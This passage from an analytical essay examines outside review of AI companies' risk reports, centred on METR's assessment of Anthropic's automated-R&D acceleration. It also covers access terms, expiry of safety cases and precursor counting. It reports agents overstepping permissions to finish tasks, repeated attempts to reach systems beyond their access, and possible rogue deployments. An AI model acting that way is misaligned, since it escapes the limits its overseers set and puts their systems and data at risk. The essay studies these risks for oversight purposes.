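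The August risk report shows what such a reviewer can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public sentence was literally consistent with that number but misleading, and nobody outside the company could have known this without seeing the private version.

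#### The threshold decision

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

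On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had gone further and written that on her reading the threshold had already been crossed. The disagreement affects how people should judge the August report, but Anthropic could act without settling it because the policy allows expected progress to count.

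### Cost, access and independence

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, not counting Anthropic staff time. METR's team met often with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew most about measuring the acceleration, and who collected data for it. Doing the same at four companies every quarter would take about nine full-time assessors. That would cost little compared with training a model, but few people have the skills, and a company's best researchers may not want to help with an assessment every quarter.

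Access matters more than money for METR, because it can assess a company only with that company's permission, and the terms of access have varied. METR is funded through donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free tokens for the work.

| Assessment | What the company could do | What METR could do |
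|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Approve or block the report | Publish after approval |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withdraw without the public being told, and redact its own non-public information | Publish without approval, and note redactions it considered highly relevant |
| R&D at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Publish its main conclusions, and disclose whether they depended on redactions |

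If a company can silently withdraw when the evidence looks bad, the published reports will tend to cover companies with better evidence. All four companies stayed in the Frontier Risk Report, so this selection effect did not distort its conclusions, but a later report on only three of them would be harder to interpret.

METR acknowledged subtler pressures. It needs good working relationships with the companies, and this affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its findings, but even a reader who accepts them could conclude that an assessor with a legal right of access would be better placed to publish bad news.

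A more modest option, which can also work well, is for an outside reviewer to assess a developer's own safety argument. For Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR saw both the full and the redacted drafts and asked for more evidence. The report and the review both went through several revisions. METR (2025) found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version indicated them accurately. The coding company could ask an outside reviewer to do the same, with access to the logs it can't publish.

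### How long a result stays valid

Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the company finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. A reader using the August report in late October would have been relying on evidence about models that Anthropic had since replaced internally.

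The faster AI progresses, the sooner any argument that a model is safely below some danger threshold stops being valid. METR's 20-hour argument about OpenAI's models could last nearly ten months with a doubling time of four months, but would have lasted less than four months with a doubling time of two.

A safety case should therefore have an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner. The coding company's claim might lapse after three months, or as soon as someone replaces the model, widens its permissions or finds a fourth severe act. The safety case should also allow for problems discovered late. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after disclosing a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A company making quarterly claims would have to reopen several of them after finding such a gap.

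### Harms too serious to count

Much of the evidence from deployment arrives after the harm. A company may accept three severe acts a quarter if each one only damages a code repository, but nobody can accept that for acts that could kill many people or put agents beyond human control. Even a perfect record would not help much. After 900,000 tasks without such an act, the upper limit on the rate is still 1 in 300,000 tasks. At that rate, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would expect about 12 catastrophes a year.

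Developers can still get warning from deployment data by counting the less serious events that tend to precede catastrophes. If a safeguard blocks 50 attempts by an agent to reach systems outside its permissions in one quarter, the developer learns about the tendency before any attempt succeeds. How well such counts predict catastrophes depends on whether the same tendency leads to both. METR found many agents that overstepped to finish a task, but none that did anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, so counting cases of overstepping may be a poor way to predict attempts to gain power.

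For the catastrophes themselves, a developer needs an inability claim or a safeguard claim that it can support before release. The coding company could give its agent an account with no access to the backups, and test that restriction without putting real data at risk. The agent might still delete a database, but the company could restore it. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments is an argument of this type on a larger scale. METR argued from what agents could not yet do and what companies could still shut down, so it did not need to count past rogue deployments.

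Anthropic avoided the delay in another way, by basing its threshold decision on a forecast. Because forecasts can be wrong, a company that acts on them will sometimes take expensive precautions too early. But if models are improving twice as fast as before, a company that waits for firm evidence will have about half as long to respond.
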